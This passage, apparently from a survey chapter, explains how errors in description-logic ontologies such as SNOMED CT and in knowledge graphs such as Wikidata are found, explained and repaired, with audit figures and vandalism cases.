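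### Removing the parts that don't matter

Readers can also get stuck on something irrelevant. One of the justifications that the students found unexpectedly hard included a condition that played no part in the argument. All three experienced users struggled to work out what the condition was for, although they eventually answered correctly.

This happens because a justification consists of whole axioms, and an axiom can contain several claims. Axiom 1 in the school example states both that every teacher is a person who teaches a course and works at a school, and that every such person is a teacher. Only the second claim helps prove that coaches are teachers.

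Horridge calls a justification *laconic* if its axioms have no superfluous parts. A laconic justification for the coaches would contain only the second half of axiom 1. It would be shorter, and it would also allow a smaller repair, since an editor could drop that half and keep the other, which may well be correct. In the BioPortal ontologies, over 82% of the justifications contained superfluous parts.

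An editor could display the original axioms with the unnecessary parts crossed out. Horridge reports that users found this appealing, but he did not test whether it helped them understand. Crossing out parts would not reduce the main difficulty in the movie example, because the vacuous condition in axiom 4 is essential to the argument.

### Adding the missing steps

The movie example becomes much easier to understand if somebody points out that axioms 2 to 5 make everything a movie. Horridge proposed adding intermediate conclusions like this one, called *lemmas*, each with its own short justification, and using the complexity model to determine which lemmas make the argument simpler.

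Choosing good lemmas takes care. A class with no members falls under every other class, because it has no member that could be an exception. The movie ontology entails that there can be no people, so it also entails both that every person is a thriller script and that no person is. These two lemmas form a short, valid proof that there can be no people, but they don't explain why. Horridge's definition rules them out by restricting which subsets of the axioms a lemma may come from.

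Later tools produce full proofs, in which each step follows from the ones before it. *The Shape of EL Proofs* (2025) compares three sets of inference rules for EL, a simple description logic, and finds that they can lead to substantially different proofs of the same simple conclusion.

It is unclear which proofs are best for readers. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) compared proofs produced by two methods for conclusions from BioPortal. The more detailed proofs were 90% longer on average, but their average step was only 10% simpler by Horridge's measure.

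They also interviewed ten people who often worked with description logics. In each of five tasks, participants generated two proofs of the same conclusion and compared how easy they were to understand. In one task, six of the ten preferred a condensed proof to a detailed one, one preferred the detailed proof, and three saw no difference. In another, about spicy ice cream in an ontology of pizzas, seven found the steps of a standard proof easier than those of a proof optimised to be short. Some participants thought that, in general, many simple steps were easier than a few intricate ones, but others disagreed because a short proof gives a better overview. The participants were unanimous only when one proof was both shorter and simpler.

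The participants were specialists giving their preferences, and the study did not test whether they understood the proofs. Since they disagreed so much, readers should probably be able to adjust the level of detail. The same group's proof viewer, Evonne, lets users list the terms they already know and leaves out explanations of axioms that use only those terms.

### Language models as explainers

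Language models could turn a formal proof into ordinary English and answer questions about it. Yang and colleagues tested how well eight models could construct the proofs. They took 350 conclusions from SNOMED CT and 70 each from a food ontology and a gene ontology. For each conclusion, a model received the axioms of one justification mixed with an equal number of irrelevant axioms on similar subjects. The model had to pick out the relevant axioms, remove their superfluous parts and write a step-by-step proof.

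The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave a complete and valid proof for nearly 80% of the SNOMED CT conclusions. Like Horridge's participants, the better models handled long chains well when each class falls under the next, and had more trouble when the axioms interacted in other ways. Irrelevant axioms also made the task harder. In a version of the test without worked examples, o4-mini's success rate fell from about 74% to 35% when there were 20 irrelevant axioms for every relevant one.

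Much stronger models are now available and would probably do better. Existing programs already find the axioms exactly, so there is little need for a language model to search for them. A model would be more useful for choosing the steps and wording them. A program can check every step of a proof in formal notation, and Yang and colleagues did this automatically, but they could not when they gave the model the axioms in English. An explanation in English could therefore depart from the logic unnoticed, as SRI's templates could in the Halo Pilot. Keeping the checked proof next to the English version would let an auditor compare the two. The study tested only the models, so it remains unclear whether their explanations would help people.

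### Noticing the error and choosing the repair

All these methods start with a conclusion that somebody wants explained. A reasoner can find some suspicious conclusions by itself, such as classes that cannot have members. It can also detect contradictions, which Horridge and colleagues found in five of the 214 published ontologies they checked. But a conclusion can be false without contradicting anything. The reasoner does not flag the conclusion that coaches are teachers, and it did not flag a well-known mistake about amputations in SNOMED CT.

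Somebody therefore has to read the conclusions. The BioPortal ontologies had an average of 1,548 conclusions each, counting only those that placed something directly under a class, and one had 49,537. According to Yang and colleagues, the three ontologies in their study may entail millions of cases of one class falling under another. At ten seconds each, one person working full-time would need about 17 months to read a million conclusions, and would have to repeat some of the work whenever the axioms changed.

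A missing conclusion is even harder to explain, because it has no justification to examine. Alrabbaa and colleagues point out that explaining why something does *not* follow requires other techniques, such as describing a situation in which all the axioms are true but the expected conclusion is false.

In description logic, deleting an axiom to fix an error can only remove conclusions, a guarantee DEC's staff did not have when they edited XCON. A reasoner can also compare the hierarchies before and after the change. But the editor still has to decide which losses are acceptable, and there may be many repairs to choose from. Rodler (2016), in *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics*, cites a knowledge base of about 1,300 axioms that had 1,782 possible repairs, any two of which would leave different conclusions. Rodler argues that people normally cannot foresee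 all the consequences of deleting a set of axioms.

Rodler's solution is to have the program ask an expert questions. It compares some of the possible repairs, finds a statement that would follow from the ontology after some of them but not others, and asks whether that statement should be true. In the school example, it might ask whether every swimming course is a course. Each answer eliminates the repairs that conflict with it, and the program then asks about the rest. If every answer eliminated half of the remaining repairs, 11 questions would be enough to choose among 1,782.

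The expert needs to know the subject but doesn't have to read a justification or understand why the error occurred. People can therefore correct an ontology that nobody fully understands. However, one wrong answer could eliminate the right repair.

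## Finding errors in SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT, the ontology with the amputation mistake, is a vocabulary that hospitals and clinics use to record diagnoses, procedures and other facts about patients. *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy* (Agrawal, 2018) traces SNOMED CT to a list of terms that the College of American Pathologists published in 1965. The vocabulary took its present form in 2002, when a successor to that list merged with another vocabulary, Clinical Terms Version 3.

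SNOMED International now owns and maintains SNOMED CT, which over 80 countries use. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026) counts over 378,000 concepts, 1.39 million descriptions (names and synonyms) and 1.33 million relationships in the international edition of December 2025. The international edition changes every month, and the US National Library of Medicine (2026) lists 30 October as the release date of the November 2026 version.

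Some of the relationships form a hierarchy. For example, viral pneumonia *is a* pneumonia. Others describe a concept by specifying, for instance, the part of the body that a disease affects. Editors write the definitions, and a reasoner uses them to infer each concept's place in the hierarchy.

Computer systems depend on SNOMED CT's hierarchy. A researcher looking for every patient with arthritis of the knee doesn't have to list all the forms of the disease, because the search also returns patients whose records contain any concept below it in the hierarchy. SNOMED International describes other uses, including decision support for clinicians, lists of patients who need follow-up, and monitoring of epidemics. If a concept is in the wrong place, all of these can go wrong even when every patient's record is correct.

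### How amputating a finger became amputating a hand

For some years, SNOMED CT classified the amputation of a finger as a kind of amputation of the hand. The mistake came from the way it represented parts of the body. Its logic could not state that a part of a part is itself a part, so a reasoner could not conclude from "the finger is part of the hand" and "the hand is part of the arm" that the finger is part of the arm. The editors got around this by giving each body part three concepts:

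- *Entire hand* is the whole hand.
- *Hand part* is anything that belongs to the hand but is less than the whole.
- *Hand structure* is the hand or any part of it.

They could then place "finger structure" under "hand part" in the hierarchy. The *is a* relation is transitive in any description logic, so the reasoner could follow the chain from the finger up to the arm.

Baader and Suntisrivaraporn (2008), in *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, show what went wrong with a simplified ontology of 12 axioms. Four of them are responsible:

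| | In English | In description logic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amputation of a finger is the same thing as an amputation whose site is a finger structure. | $\text{AmpOfFinger} \equiv \text{Amp} \sqcap \exists \text{site}.\text{Finger}_S$ |
| 2 | Amputation of a hand is the same thing as an amputation whose site is a hand structure. | $\text{AmpOfHand} \equiv \text{Amp} \sqcap \exists \text{site}.\text{Hand}_S$ |
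| 3 | Every finger structure is a hand part. | $\text{Finger}_S \sqsubseteq \text{Hand}_P$ |
| 4 | Every hand part is a hand structure, and is part of an entire hand. | $\text{Hand}_P \sqsubseteq \text{Hand}_S \sqcap \exists \text{part}.\text{Hand}_E$ |

Axioms 3 and 4 imply that a finger structure is a hand structure. An amputation whose site is a finger structure therefore has a hand structure as its site, which is all that axiom 2 requires. The same reasoning applies further up the arm, so SNOMED CT also classified the amputation of a finger as an amputation of the upper limb.

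The real definitions were more complicated. In the January 2005 release, the justification consisted of six of the 379,704 axioms. A program found it in about half a second after narrowing the search to a module of 57 axioms.

All four axioms in the table are easy to read, and axioms 3 and 4 are correct. If "injury" replaces "amputation" throughout, the four axioms prove that an injury to a finger is an injury to the hand, which is what a doctor would want. Deleting axiom 3 or 4 would remove this correct conclusion along with the false one about amputations. It is better to rewrite axioms 1 and 2 so that the site is the *entire* finger or the *entire* hand. An entire finger is a hand structure but not an entire hand, so the false conclusion no longer follows.

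An editor would have had to know that "structure" was right for injuries but wrong for amputations. The wording of axiom 1 would not have shown this, since most readers would take "finger structure" to mean a finger.

The maintainers knew about the weakness. Kent Spackman, who worked for the organisation now called SNOMED International, co-wrote a paper on replacing the three-concept scheme, *How should parthood relations be expressed in SNOMED CT?*, with Baader, Schulz and one other colleague. A slightly richer logic can state directly that a part of a part is a part of the whole, which makes the scheme unnecessary. But thousands of definitions already used the scheme, and it is still in the January 2026 edition of the editors' guide, according to SNOMED International's *Anatomical Concept Model*.

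### Heart attacks, diabetes and the arteries of the foot

In 2011 Alan Rector, Sam Brandt and Thomas Schneider published an audit that found many errors in SNOMED CT concepts that doctors use every day. They started from the Core Problem List Subset, the National Library of Medicine's selection of concepts for the "problem lists" in patients' records. They looked at where the reasoner had placed these concepts and traced each oddity to its cause. Then they changed the cause and ran the reasoner again to confirm that the change had only the intended effect.

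They found that SNOMED CT did not classify myocardial infarction (a heart attack) as ischaemic heart disease, which is heart disease caused by poor blood supply. It classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen, placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen, and treated the complications of high blood pressure inconsistently.

A search for patients with ischaemic heart disease would therefore have missed those whose records mentioned only a heart attack. A search for abdominal disease would have returned everyone with diabetes.

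The definition of a heart attack shows how a careful reader can miss such a gap. SNOMED International's *Knowledge Representation* defines myocardial infarction as a disease whose site is the heart muscle and whose abnormality is an infarct. Each part is true. A doctor knows that an infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood, and so reads ischaemia into the definition without noticing that it isn't there. The reasoner can infer ischaemia only if another axiom, perhaps in the hierarchy of abnormalities, links it to infarcts.

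SNOMED CT wrongly implied that diabetes is an abdominal disease. Rector and his colleagues attributed this error to the way SNOMED CT assigned sites to diseases that affect the whole body. Because the pancreas is in the abdomen, a definition that locates diabetes in the pancreas also classifies it as an abdominal disease. The three-concept scheme for anatomy caused the misplaced arteries.

Most of the problems they found were systematic, and in many cases they needed a reasoner to identify the cause. They concluded that they could not use the hierarchy in their own applications without significant changes, but they did not want SNOMED CT to abandon its logic. Correcting one faulty pattern usually repairs all the errors it causes, which would be impossible in a hierarchy whose links people had drawn one by one.

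The audit was preliminary, and its authors acknowledged that doctors might not agree with every judgement. It took less than three person-months, which is very little for an ontology of this size.

### What an error does to a patient search

Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, measured the damage in real records. They used the diagnoses of about 7 million Americans who had been tested for COVID-19 or had an acute respiratory illness. They took 407 missing links and 48 wrong ones that experts had confirmed in earlier audits, and calculated how many patients a search would return with and without each error. These are some of their examples:

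| Error in the hierarchy | Search | Patients found | Patients found after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoarthritis of the knee is missing | Arthritis of knee | 47,552 | 660,907 |
| Lesion of joint is missing | Finding of lesion | 2,165 | 1,605,587 |
| Cerebellar ataxic gait is missing | Cerebellar gait | 33,246 | 33,249 |
| Closed injury of head is wrongly included | Closed wound of head | 201,061 | 193,926 |
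| Finding of thought content is wrongly included | Disturbance in content of thought | 212,681 | 8 |

A study of knee arthritis that relied on this search would have included only about 7% of the patients it should have. The search in the last row was just as bad, but it included too many patients. The hierarchy counted a "finding" about someone's thoughts as a disturbance, which it need not be, and almost everyone in the results was there for that reason.

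At the other extreme, the missing link for cerebellar ataxic gait made the search miss three patients. For 16 of the 48 wrong links, the searches returned no patients. Hao and colleagues suggest that the maintainers could use such figures to decide what to correct first. This seems sensible, because no reader could guess from the concepts alone that the missing arthritis link affects 200,000 times as many patients as the missing gait link.

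They also report that the errors significantly reduced the accuracy of searches. That test adds little, because a missing link can only lower the number of relevant patients found. On average, searches for arthritis of the knee and every broader concept above it still found about 97% of the patients they should have. Somebody who looked only at totals for broad categories would probably not notice the errors.

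### How auditors choose what to check

Baader and Suntisrivaraporn counted more than five million conclusions of the form "every A is a B" in the 2005 release of SNOMED CT. That is too many to read, so auditors use programs to pick out suspicious places for experts to review.

Yehoshua Perl, James Geller, Michael Halper and colleagues developed summaries of the SNOMED CT hierarchy that are small enough for a person to review. A program groups concepts whose definitions use the same set of attribute types, such as site and abnormality, into an *area*. It then divides each area into smaller groups, each consisting of one top concept and the concepts below it. If nearly all fractures have both a site and an abnormality, a fracture with no site ends up in a different area, where an auditor may notice that it doesn't belong.

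*Structural Patterns under X-Rays* notes that the parts of an ontology that follow no clear pattern tend to have more defects, so unusual concepts deserve attention. But some variety is legitimate, since a surgical operation and a scan need different attributes. The study counted 852 patterns in how editors had defined concepts, 92% of them in the hierarchies for clinical findings and procedures. It also notes that grouping suspicious concepts doesn't easily reveal where the problem began.

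**Looking for irregular fragments.** Licong Cui and colleagues search for places where the hierarchy branches in an odd way. Two broad concepts often have narrower concepts in common, and in a tidy hierarchy one of these sits above all the others. The knee example illustrates the method:

1. The program takes two broad concepts, "arthritis" and "disorder of knee". Both "arthritis of knee" and "osteoarthritis of knee" fall under each of them.
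2. If osteoarthritis of the knee were below arthritis of the knee, as it should be, arthritis of the knee would be the single highest concept they share. With the link missing, there are two.
3. The program extracts this fragment of the hierarchy, called a *non-lattice subgraph*, and compares the names in it. Osteoarthritis is a kind of arthritis and the rest of the two names is the same, so it proposes the missing link.
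4. An expert accepts or rejects the proposal.

The odd shape can also mean that a concept is missing, so the program can't settle the matter alone.

**Comparing names with definitions.** Mougin, Bodenreider and Burgun explain in *Looking for Anemia (and Other Disorders) in SNOMED CT* that a concept's meaning is spread across its name, its place in the hierarchy and, if it has one, its logical definition. These can conflict. In 2016, Olivier Bodenreider looked for such conflicts by turning the words in each name into a second, rough definition. He used a reasoner to build a new hierarchy from the rough definitions and compared it with the official one. For 15,833 disorders and procedures, this produced 559 links that the official hierarchy lacked, and 78% of them were valid.

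In more than 400 cases, the labels were a better guide to the hierarchy than the definitions. This is odd for a logical ontology, because the program doesn't normally use the labels in its reasoning.

In an audit published in 2023, Abeysinghe and colleagues trained a neural network on names, definitions and the existing hierarchy to predict links that should exist. Hao Liu and colleagues used BERT, a language model from 2018, for the related task of placing a new concept in the hierarchy from its name alone. BERT is far weaker than today's models, so its performance is weak evidence of what they could do. These predictions come without justifications, so an expert has to judge them using medical knowledge.

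Hao and colleagues collected the results of six audits for missing links:

| Method | Release audited | Missing links confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Word patterns in irregular fragments | September 2015 | 59 |
| Irregular fragments with richer word lists | September 2017 | 185 |
| Words and noun phrases in all names | September 2017 | 90 |
| Replacing noun phrases with more general ones | September 2019 | 173 |
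| Neural network | September 2019 | 216 |
| Replacing part of a name, using known links | March 2022 | 89 |

The totals depend on how many proposals the experts had time to review, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In the last audit, the program proposed 3,228 missing links, and a physician reviewed a random sample of 100 and found 89 valid. If that rate holds for the rest, the method found nearly 2,900 valid links, most of which nobody had reviewed.

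The 89% and 78% figures cover only the pairs that a program had singled out, so neither is an error rate for SNOMED CT. They do show that the programs are effective at selecting pairs with missing links, because two concepts picked at random would hardly ever be missing one. To find out how many errors the programs overlook, experts would also have to review a sample of concepts that no program had flagged.

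Lee and colleagues provide the nearest thing to an unselected group of concepts. One of them examined all 58 concepts for computed tomography scans in the Canadian extension of SNOMED CT and found at least one potential problem in 38. Most of the problems were incomplete or inconsistent wording and departures from the editorial rules, and none was an outright false statement. Because the concepts come from one specialised part of a national extension, the figure can't serve as a control for the audits of the international edition.

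All six audits in the table looked for missing links, but the finger amputation error was an extra link. A more recent method from Cui's group looks for extra links, and a physician confirmed 67 of them in the hierarchies for findings and procedures.

### One name, two readings

An auditor must know what two concepts mean before calling the link between them wrong. One of Hao and colleagues' examples is "toxic metabolic encephalopathy", a disturbance of the brain. SNOMED CT had placed both toxic encephalopathy and metabolic encephalopathy under it, which is correct if the name means "toxic *or* metabolic". The experts rejected both links and held that toxic metabolic encephalopathy should itself be a kind of toxic encephalopathy, as it would be if the name means "toxic *and* metabolic".

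A search for the concept returned 192,904 patients. Removing only the metabolic link would have reduced that to 68,056. Readers can't tell from the name which result is right, and two coders who read it differently would record the same patient under different concepts.

This seems to be common, judging by SNOMED International's own records. Lee and colleagues counted 32,800 concepts that it had withdrawn as ambiguous by December 2025, compared with 2,545 for technical errors. It had withdrawn another 38,888 as duplicates, which also split patients between two codes for the same thing. When specialists matched part of SNOMED CT to a draft of ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, they found that in more than a third of cases the logical definition did not fit the intuitive meaning of the name.

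People who enter data don't always use a concept as intended. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* warns that some records list a cancer diagnosis under a concept meant for laboratory reports on tissue samples, so a search for diseases won't find it. Researchers may also disagree with the hierarchy without either being wrong, for example about whether diabetes during pregnancy belongs in a study of diabetes. The paper still recommends using the hierarchy to define groups of patients, because the definitions are short and other researchers can reproduce them.

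Specialists in quality control can also disagree about how to classify an error. Lee and colleagues wrote a set of definitions for the kinds of error in SNOMED CT. When the three used it independently to classify ten problems, they all agreed on six, and they resolved the other four by discussion. One dispute was about concepts that editors had marked as incompletely defined even though their definitions were complete. The three variously called this incorrect, inconsistent and contrary to the rules.

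### Release tests and repairs

SNOMED International checks every release before publication. Its validation tools, published in 2017, included over 200 scripts. SNOMED International's *Quality Assurance* lists some of the formal rules. For example, every active concept must have at least one active axiom, and no active axiom may mention a withdrawn concept. These rules catch mistakes that would be very hard to find by eye, but they mostly concern form, and the faulty axioms about fingers and hands were well formed.

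Rector and his colleagues recommended a different kind of test, borrowed from software engineering. Each time somebody finds an error, the editors would add a check for it, along with checks for unwanted side effects, and run the whole collection before every release. A check that finger amputations don't fall under hand amputations would take one line and would still work after somebody reorganised the anatomy. The checks can only cover errors that people have already thought of.

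Specialists have since checked the names and hierarchy of the concepts for the anatomy of the trunk against reference works and corrected the errors they found. Changes to SNOMED CT come from users' requests, quality projects and work with specialist groups, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT June 2026 International Edition* (2026).

Some of the errors that auditors reported have been corrected. In the January 2026 editors' guide, ischaemic heart disease explicitly includes myocardial infarction (SNOMED International's *Ischemia*). By September 2023, 368 of the 812 missing links in the six audits had been added, and 19 of the 67 wrong links had been corrected. That is a respectable record for a standard that volunteers help maintain and many countries have to agree on, but more than half of the missing links were still missing, some of them eight years after the release in which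 auditors had found the problem.

SNOMED International usually records a reason when it withdraws a concept or a description, but not when it withdraws a relationship. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how many errors in the hierarchy it has found and corrected on its own. They have to compare releases and guess which changes were corrections.

Programs have searched large parts of SNOMED CT for particular kinds of error, but experts have reviewed very little of it. The 812 confirmed gaps involve at most 1,624 concepts, or about 0.4% of the total. Bodenreider's program compared 15,833 concepts, about 4% of today's total, and people read only the places where the two hierarchies differed.

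The task is less hopeless than those percentages make it look, because doctors use some concepts far more than others. Rector and his colleagues estimated that a small team with good tools could thoroughly check the Core Problem List Subset in under two years. They expected the subset to cover a high proportion of SNOMED CT's actual use, and most of the corrections to spread to the rest of SNOMED CT through its logic.

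## Wikidata and industrial knowledge graphs

Wikidata is a free knowledge graph that the Wikimedia Foundation, which also runs Wikipedia, has hosted since 2012. Almost anyone can edit it, whereas SNOMED CT's editors follow a common guide. Wikidata also lacks a reasoner like SNOMED CT's, which works out where each concept belongs. According to *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025), search engines and voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa use Wikidata, so a volunteer's edit can reach people who have never heard of it.

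### What a statement contains

At its simplest, a Wikidata statement is a triple such as "Lionel Messi, *country of citizenship*, Argentina". Wikidata calls the things it describes *items* and gives each one a number (Messi is Q615). Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations*, use Messi's entry to show what else editors can attach to a statement:

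- *Qualifiers* add detail, such as the year in which the citizenship began.
- *References* give the source.
- A *rank* marks the statement as preferred, normal or deprecated. Editors deprecate a statement that has gone out of date or turned out to be wrong, which keeps it on record. One example, from Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata*, is the statement that Pluto is a planet.

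A reader who doubts a Wikidata statement can look up its source, if it has one, whereas MYCIN's rules came without reasons. But each Wikidata reference supports a single statement, so a conclusion that depends on several statements has no source of its own.

By 2026 Wikidata had about 122 million items. Shenoy and colleagues counted 1.15 billion statements in December 2020, and there are more now. The Civic Tech Field Guide lists 25,203 recent contributors for May 2025. *Formalizing Property Constraints in Wikidata* (Ferranti and Polleres, 2022) reports a similar figure of over 24,000 active users, including *bots*, which are programs that edit automatically. Wikidata receives about ten edits a second.

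At ten seconds per statement, 25,000 contributors could read the whole 2020 version of Wikidata in a little over three weeks of full-time work. As with Cyc, reading every statement would not show them what the statements imply together.

### Why constraints don't block edits

Wikidata doesn't compute the consequences of its statements. *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (Patel-Schneider and Doğan, 2024) explains that Wikidata has no formal definition of even its most basic relations, and that users have to combine statements in their own queries. An absurd conclusion therefore appears only when someone's query or product combines the statements that imply it, which may be years after the edits that caused it.

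To catch mistakes earlier, the community writes *property constraints*, which are rules about how to use a property. There are more than 30 types. Each constraint can be mandatory, suggested or neither. Shenoy and colleagues checked five common types across the whole of Wikidata:

| Constraint | Example | Violations | Share of statements checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Only people, animals, robots and a few other kinds of thing can have an occupation | 3.6 million | 0.7% |
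| Value type | The value has to be a job, a profession or something similar | 1.1 million | 0.6% |
| Required statement | An item with an occupation needs an *instance of* statement too | 4.5 million | 1.5% |
| Inverse | If one item names a stepparent, the stepparent's item must point back | 0.3 million | 3.2% |
| Symmetric | If A is B's spouse, B must be A's spouse | 0.1 million | 1.9% |

Editors mostly respect the mandatory constraints. Only 0.08% of statements broke a mandatory type constraint, compared with 20% for suggested ones. But these percentages don't measure how many statements are false. The false statement that Messi is a citizen of Brazil would satisfy both kinds of type constraint, because Messi is a person and Brazil is a country.

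A true statement can also break a constraint. In *WiCleanData*, Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald (2026) report about 6 million type violations in May 2026 and note that many of the statements are correct. For example, Wikidata flagged the statement that Max, an animal actor, is known for *The Mask*, because whoever wrote the constraint had not allowed for individual animals. Shenoy and colleagues found that all 64 uses of the property *towards*, meant for transport stops, violated its constraint. In 28 of them, editors had used it to record which way blood flows through a vein. Here it makes more sense to change the constraint than the statements.

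This is a good reason not to block every edit that breaks a constraint. Another is that a violation often doesn't show what to correct. If A's item names B as a spouse and B's item doesn't mention A, either B's item is missing a statement or the one in A's item is false. Patel-Schneider and Doğan say that such edits are allowed partly because the community is hostile to anything that makes editing harder. Editors never have to confirm an edit that causes a problem, and they often see no warning.

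Editors do fix many violations. Shenoy and colleagues collected 76.5 million statements that editors had permanently removed since 2014. Of those subject to a mandatory type constraint, a third had violated it, about 400 times the rate among the statements that remained. They also found that most violations involve a small number of properties, so well-chosen corrections could remove many at once.

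### How a mayor becomes a position

Constraints mostly check one statement and its immediate surroundings. The class hierarchy causes harder problems because its errors can run through long chains of statements. The hierarchy uses two relations, *instance of*, which links a member to its class ("Earth is a planet"), and *subclass of*, which links a narrower class to a broader one ("a terrestrial planet is a planet"). English uses "is a" for both, and editors often confuse them.

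A class can also be a member of another class. Cecil the lion is an instance of *lion*, and *lion* is an instance of *species*. Cecil is not a species, because membership passes along *subclass of* links but not along *instance of* links. Using the wrong relation therefore changes what can be inferred.

Dadalto, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of large-scale conceptual disarray in multi-level taxonomies in Wikidata*, give an example with three statements:

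1. Frank Hilker is an instance of *mayor*.
2. *Mayor* is a subclass of *public office*.
3. *Public office* is a subclass of *position*.

All three sound reasonable, but together they imply that Hilker is a public office, and therefore a position, because every member of a subclass is also a member of the broader class. By the same rule, he is also an "artificial entity", a class further up the hierarchy.

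The researchers suspect that the second statement is wrong. If *mayor* were an instance of *position*, as *lion* is of *species*, the conclusion would no longer follow. An editor could also change the first statement, since Wikidata has a separate property, *position held*, for linking people to their jobs. As with the hospital's rules about the medicine store, each statement has a sensible reading, and there is more than one way to repair the combination.

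Brasileiro, Almeida and colleagues (2016), in *Applying a Multi-Level Modeling Theory to Assess Taxonomic Hierarchies in Wikidata*, had already found that Wikidata's hierarchy implied that Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, was a profession. They examined 17,819 classes that were also used as classes of classes or as members of other classes. Of these, 85% were involved in this kind of conflict, where something is both a member and a subclass of the same class.

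By September 2020, Dadalto and colleagues found just over 2 million such conflicts. They also counted a related pattern, in which a class is a subclass of two classes, one of which is a member of the other. They found 646 cases using only direct *subclass of* links, and about 3 million when they followed chains of up to eight links. An editor who checked only the direct links would miss almost all of these.

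Most of the 2 million conflicts came from a few decisions repeated by software, which makes the total less alarming. Genes and proteins account for 85% of the conflicts. Editors and bots had imported these entries in bulk from biological databases without settling whether each was a class or a member of one.

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, Zhao and Takeda (2025) randomly sampled items from six subject areas. In most areas, at least 40% of the sampled items had structural inconsistencies, and in some, nearly all did. They warn that failing their strict standard doesn't always mean the data is unreliable. Still, the problem persists after nearly a decade of published complaints.

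The basic structure is sounder. Every class should connect to the most general one, *entity*, and *A Multi-Axial Mindset for Ontology Design Lessons from Wikidata's Polyhierarchical Structure* (2025) reports that only 28,648 of 4.24 million classes did not. But Peng and colleagues report an average of 75 different paths to the top, so someone who has found one path sensible has usually left dozens unchecked.

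### What happened when people tried to fix it

In July 2024 Patel-Schneider and Doğan corrected some of these errors by hand. They had found 120 items that Wikidata treated as instances of themselves. This was correct for seven very general classes, such as *entity*, but the other 113 items, some of them people, were mistakes. Wikidata also had 1,413 classes with at least six levels of membership, which is almost certainly too many levels. After the researchers broke the 113 loops and corrected some related errors, the number of such classes fell to 722.

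Their correction in chemistry was less successful. They removed a link that had placed more than 3,000 classes on two incompatible levels, as if *lion* and *species* were the same sort of class. The number of conflicts then rose from 3,159 to 3,446. Other people had kept editing in the meantime, but the researchers also found further conflicts within biochemistry that their correction had not touched. For example, *protein family* was placed on one level directly and on another through a different class. In logical ontology terms, the false conclusion had several justifications, and they had removed only one.

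Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024) had more encouraging results with *disjoint* classes, which cannot share members. In *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, they found about 10 million cases where a class or an item fell under two disjoint classes. They then searched for "culprits", the most general classes at which a conflict appears, and found 14,480. More than 10,000 of these came from one class, *gene*, which editors had used both for a sequence of information and for a physical molecule. The violations appeared only among its subclasses, so someone inspecting them one by one could have corrected thousands of entries without reaching the cause.

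Someone still has to decide what *gene* should mean. The pair had to make the same decision about *biological sequence*, which was causing about 50,000 violations. They classified it as data, removed its link to physical structures, and cited an outside ontology to reduce objections from other editors.

Peng and colleagues tried to automate such decisions. In May 2026 Wikidata still classified *film* as a kind of *condition*. The chain between them included a link from *video work* to *video recording*, which Wikidata described as a technique. The researchers asked three language models whether each link in the hierarchy made sense and took a majority vote. They then merged or removed classes, simplified the constraints and discarded every statement that still broke a constraint. The result had 35,000 classes instead of 4.2 million, an average of five paths to the top of the hierarchy, and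 no type violations.

The method guarantees the last figure. It dropped 7% of the statements, some only because a type was missing. The models also checked one link at a time, and Peng and colleagues admit that this overlooks long chains. For example, *book* is correctly a kind of communications medium, but the cleaned hierarchy still leads from there to *state*, which seems wrong. A checker that approves each link separately can miss such errors, as the people who wrote the links did.

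### Vandalism

Deliberate damage is rare by comparison. In 2015, Stefan Heindorf and colleagues built the first collection of vandalism in a knowledge base and found more than 100,000 cases among Wikidata's 24 million manual edits, or about 0.4%. More than half were in text such as names and descriptions.

Because vandalism is rare, even an accurate detector raises many false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of vandalism and wrongly flags only 1% of other edits. Of 100,000 edits, 400 are vandalism. The detector would catch 360 of those but also flag 996 harmless edits, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

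Wikidata's volunteers therefore use detectors mainly to choose which edits to review first. Since 2016 they have had ORES, which relies mostly on information about the editor and the circumstances of the edit. It makes only simple checks of the content, such as whether the edit changes a date of birth. Trokhymovych and colleagues built a detector that turns each change into text and gives it to a multilingual language model. To catch 99% of the vandalism in a test set of human edits, reviewers would have to read 55% of the edits using ORES and 29% using the new detector. To catch 90% with the new detector, they would have to read 9%.

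In these figures, an edit counts as vandalism if somebody later reversed it, so damage that nobody noticed counts as a good edit. To check these labels, the team asked an experienced editor to judge 1,000 edits, and the editor was unsure about 245. The team chose the sample to cover the full range of detector scores, so this isn't the rate for ordinary edits. It does suggest that even someone who knows Wikidata well can find it hard to tell damage from an honest correction.

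Such damage can spread before anyone reverses it. In 2017, iPhone users who asked for Bulgaria's national anthem got the answer "Despacito", a pop song, because somebody had vandalised the country's Wikidata entry.

### A word in a Google panel

A better-documented case began on Wikipedia. On 31 May 2018, Vice News reported that Google listed "Nazism" as an ideology of the California Republican Party. The word appeared in a *knowledge panel*, the box of facts Google shows beside some search results.

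People could trace the word within hours because Wikipedia's edit history is public. An anonymous user had added it to the party's article on 24 May, and another editor removed it a week later, according to NDTV. When somebody made a similar change on the afternoon of the report, an editor reversed it within a minute, so how long such damage lasts depends on who is watching the article.

Google also said the cause was vandalism on Wikipedia, and told Vice News that no Google employee had added the word, as Fortune (2018) reported. The Wikimedia Foundation agreed that vandalism was the cause but said Wikipedia's readers had not been able to see it, according to Engadget's *Google search showed ‘Nazism’ as a California Republican Party ideology* (2018). If so, software picked up vandalism that a person reading the article could not have noticed.

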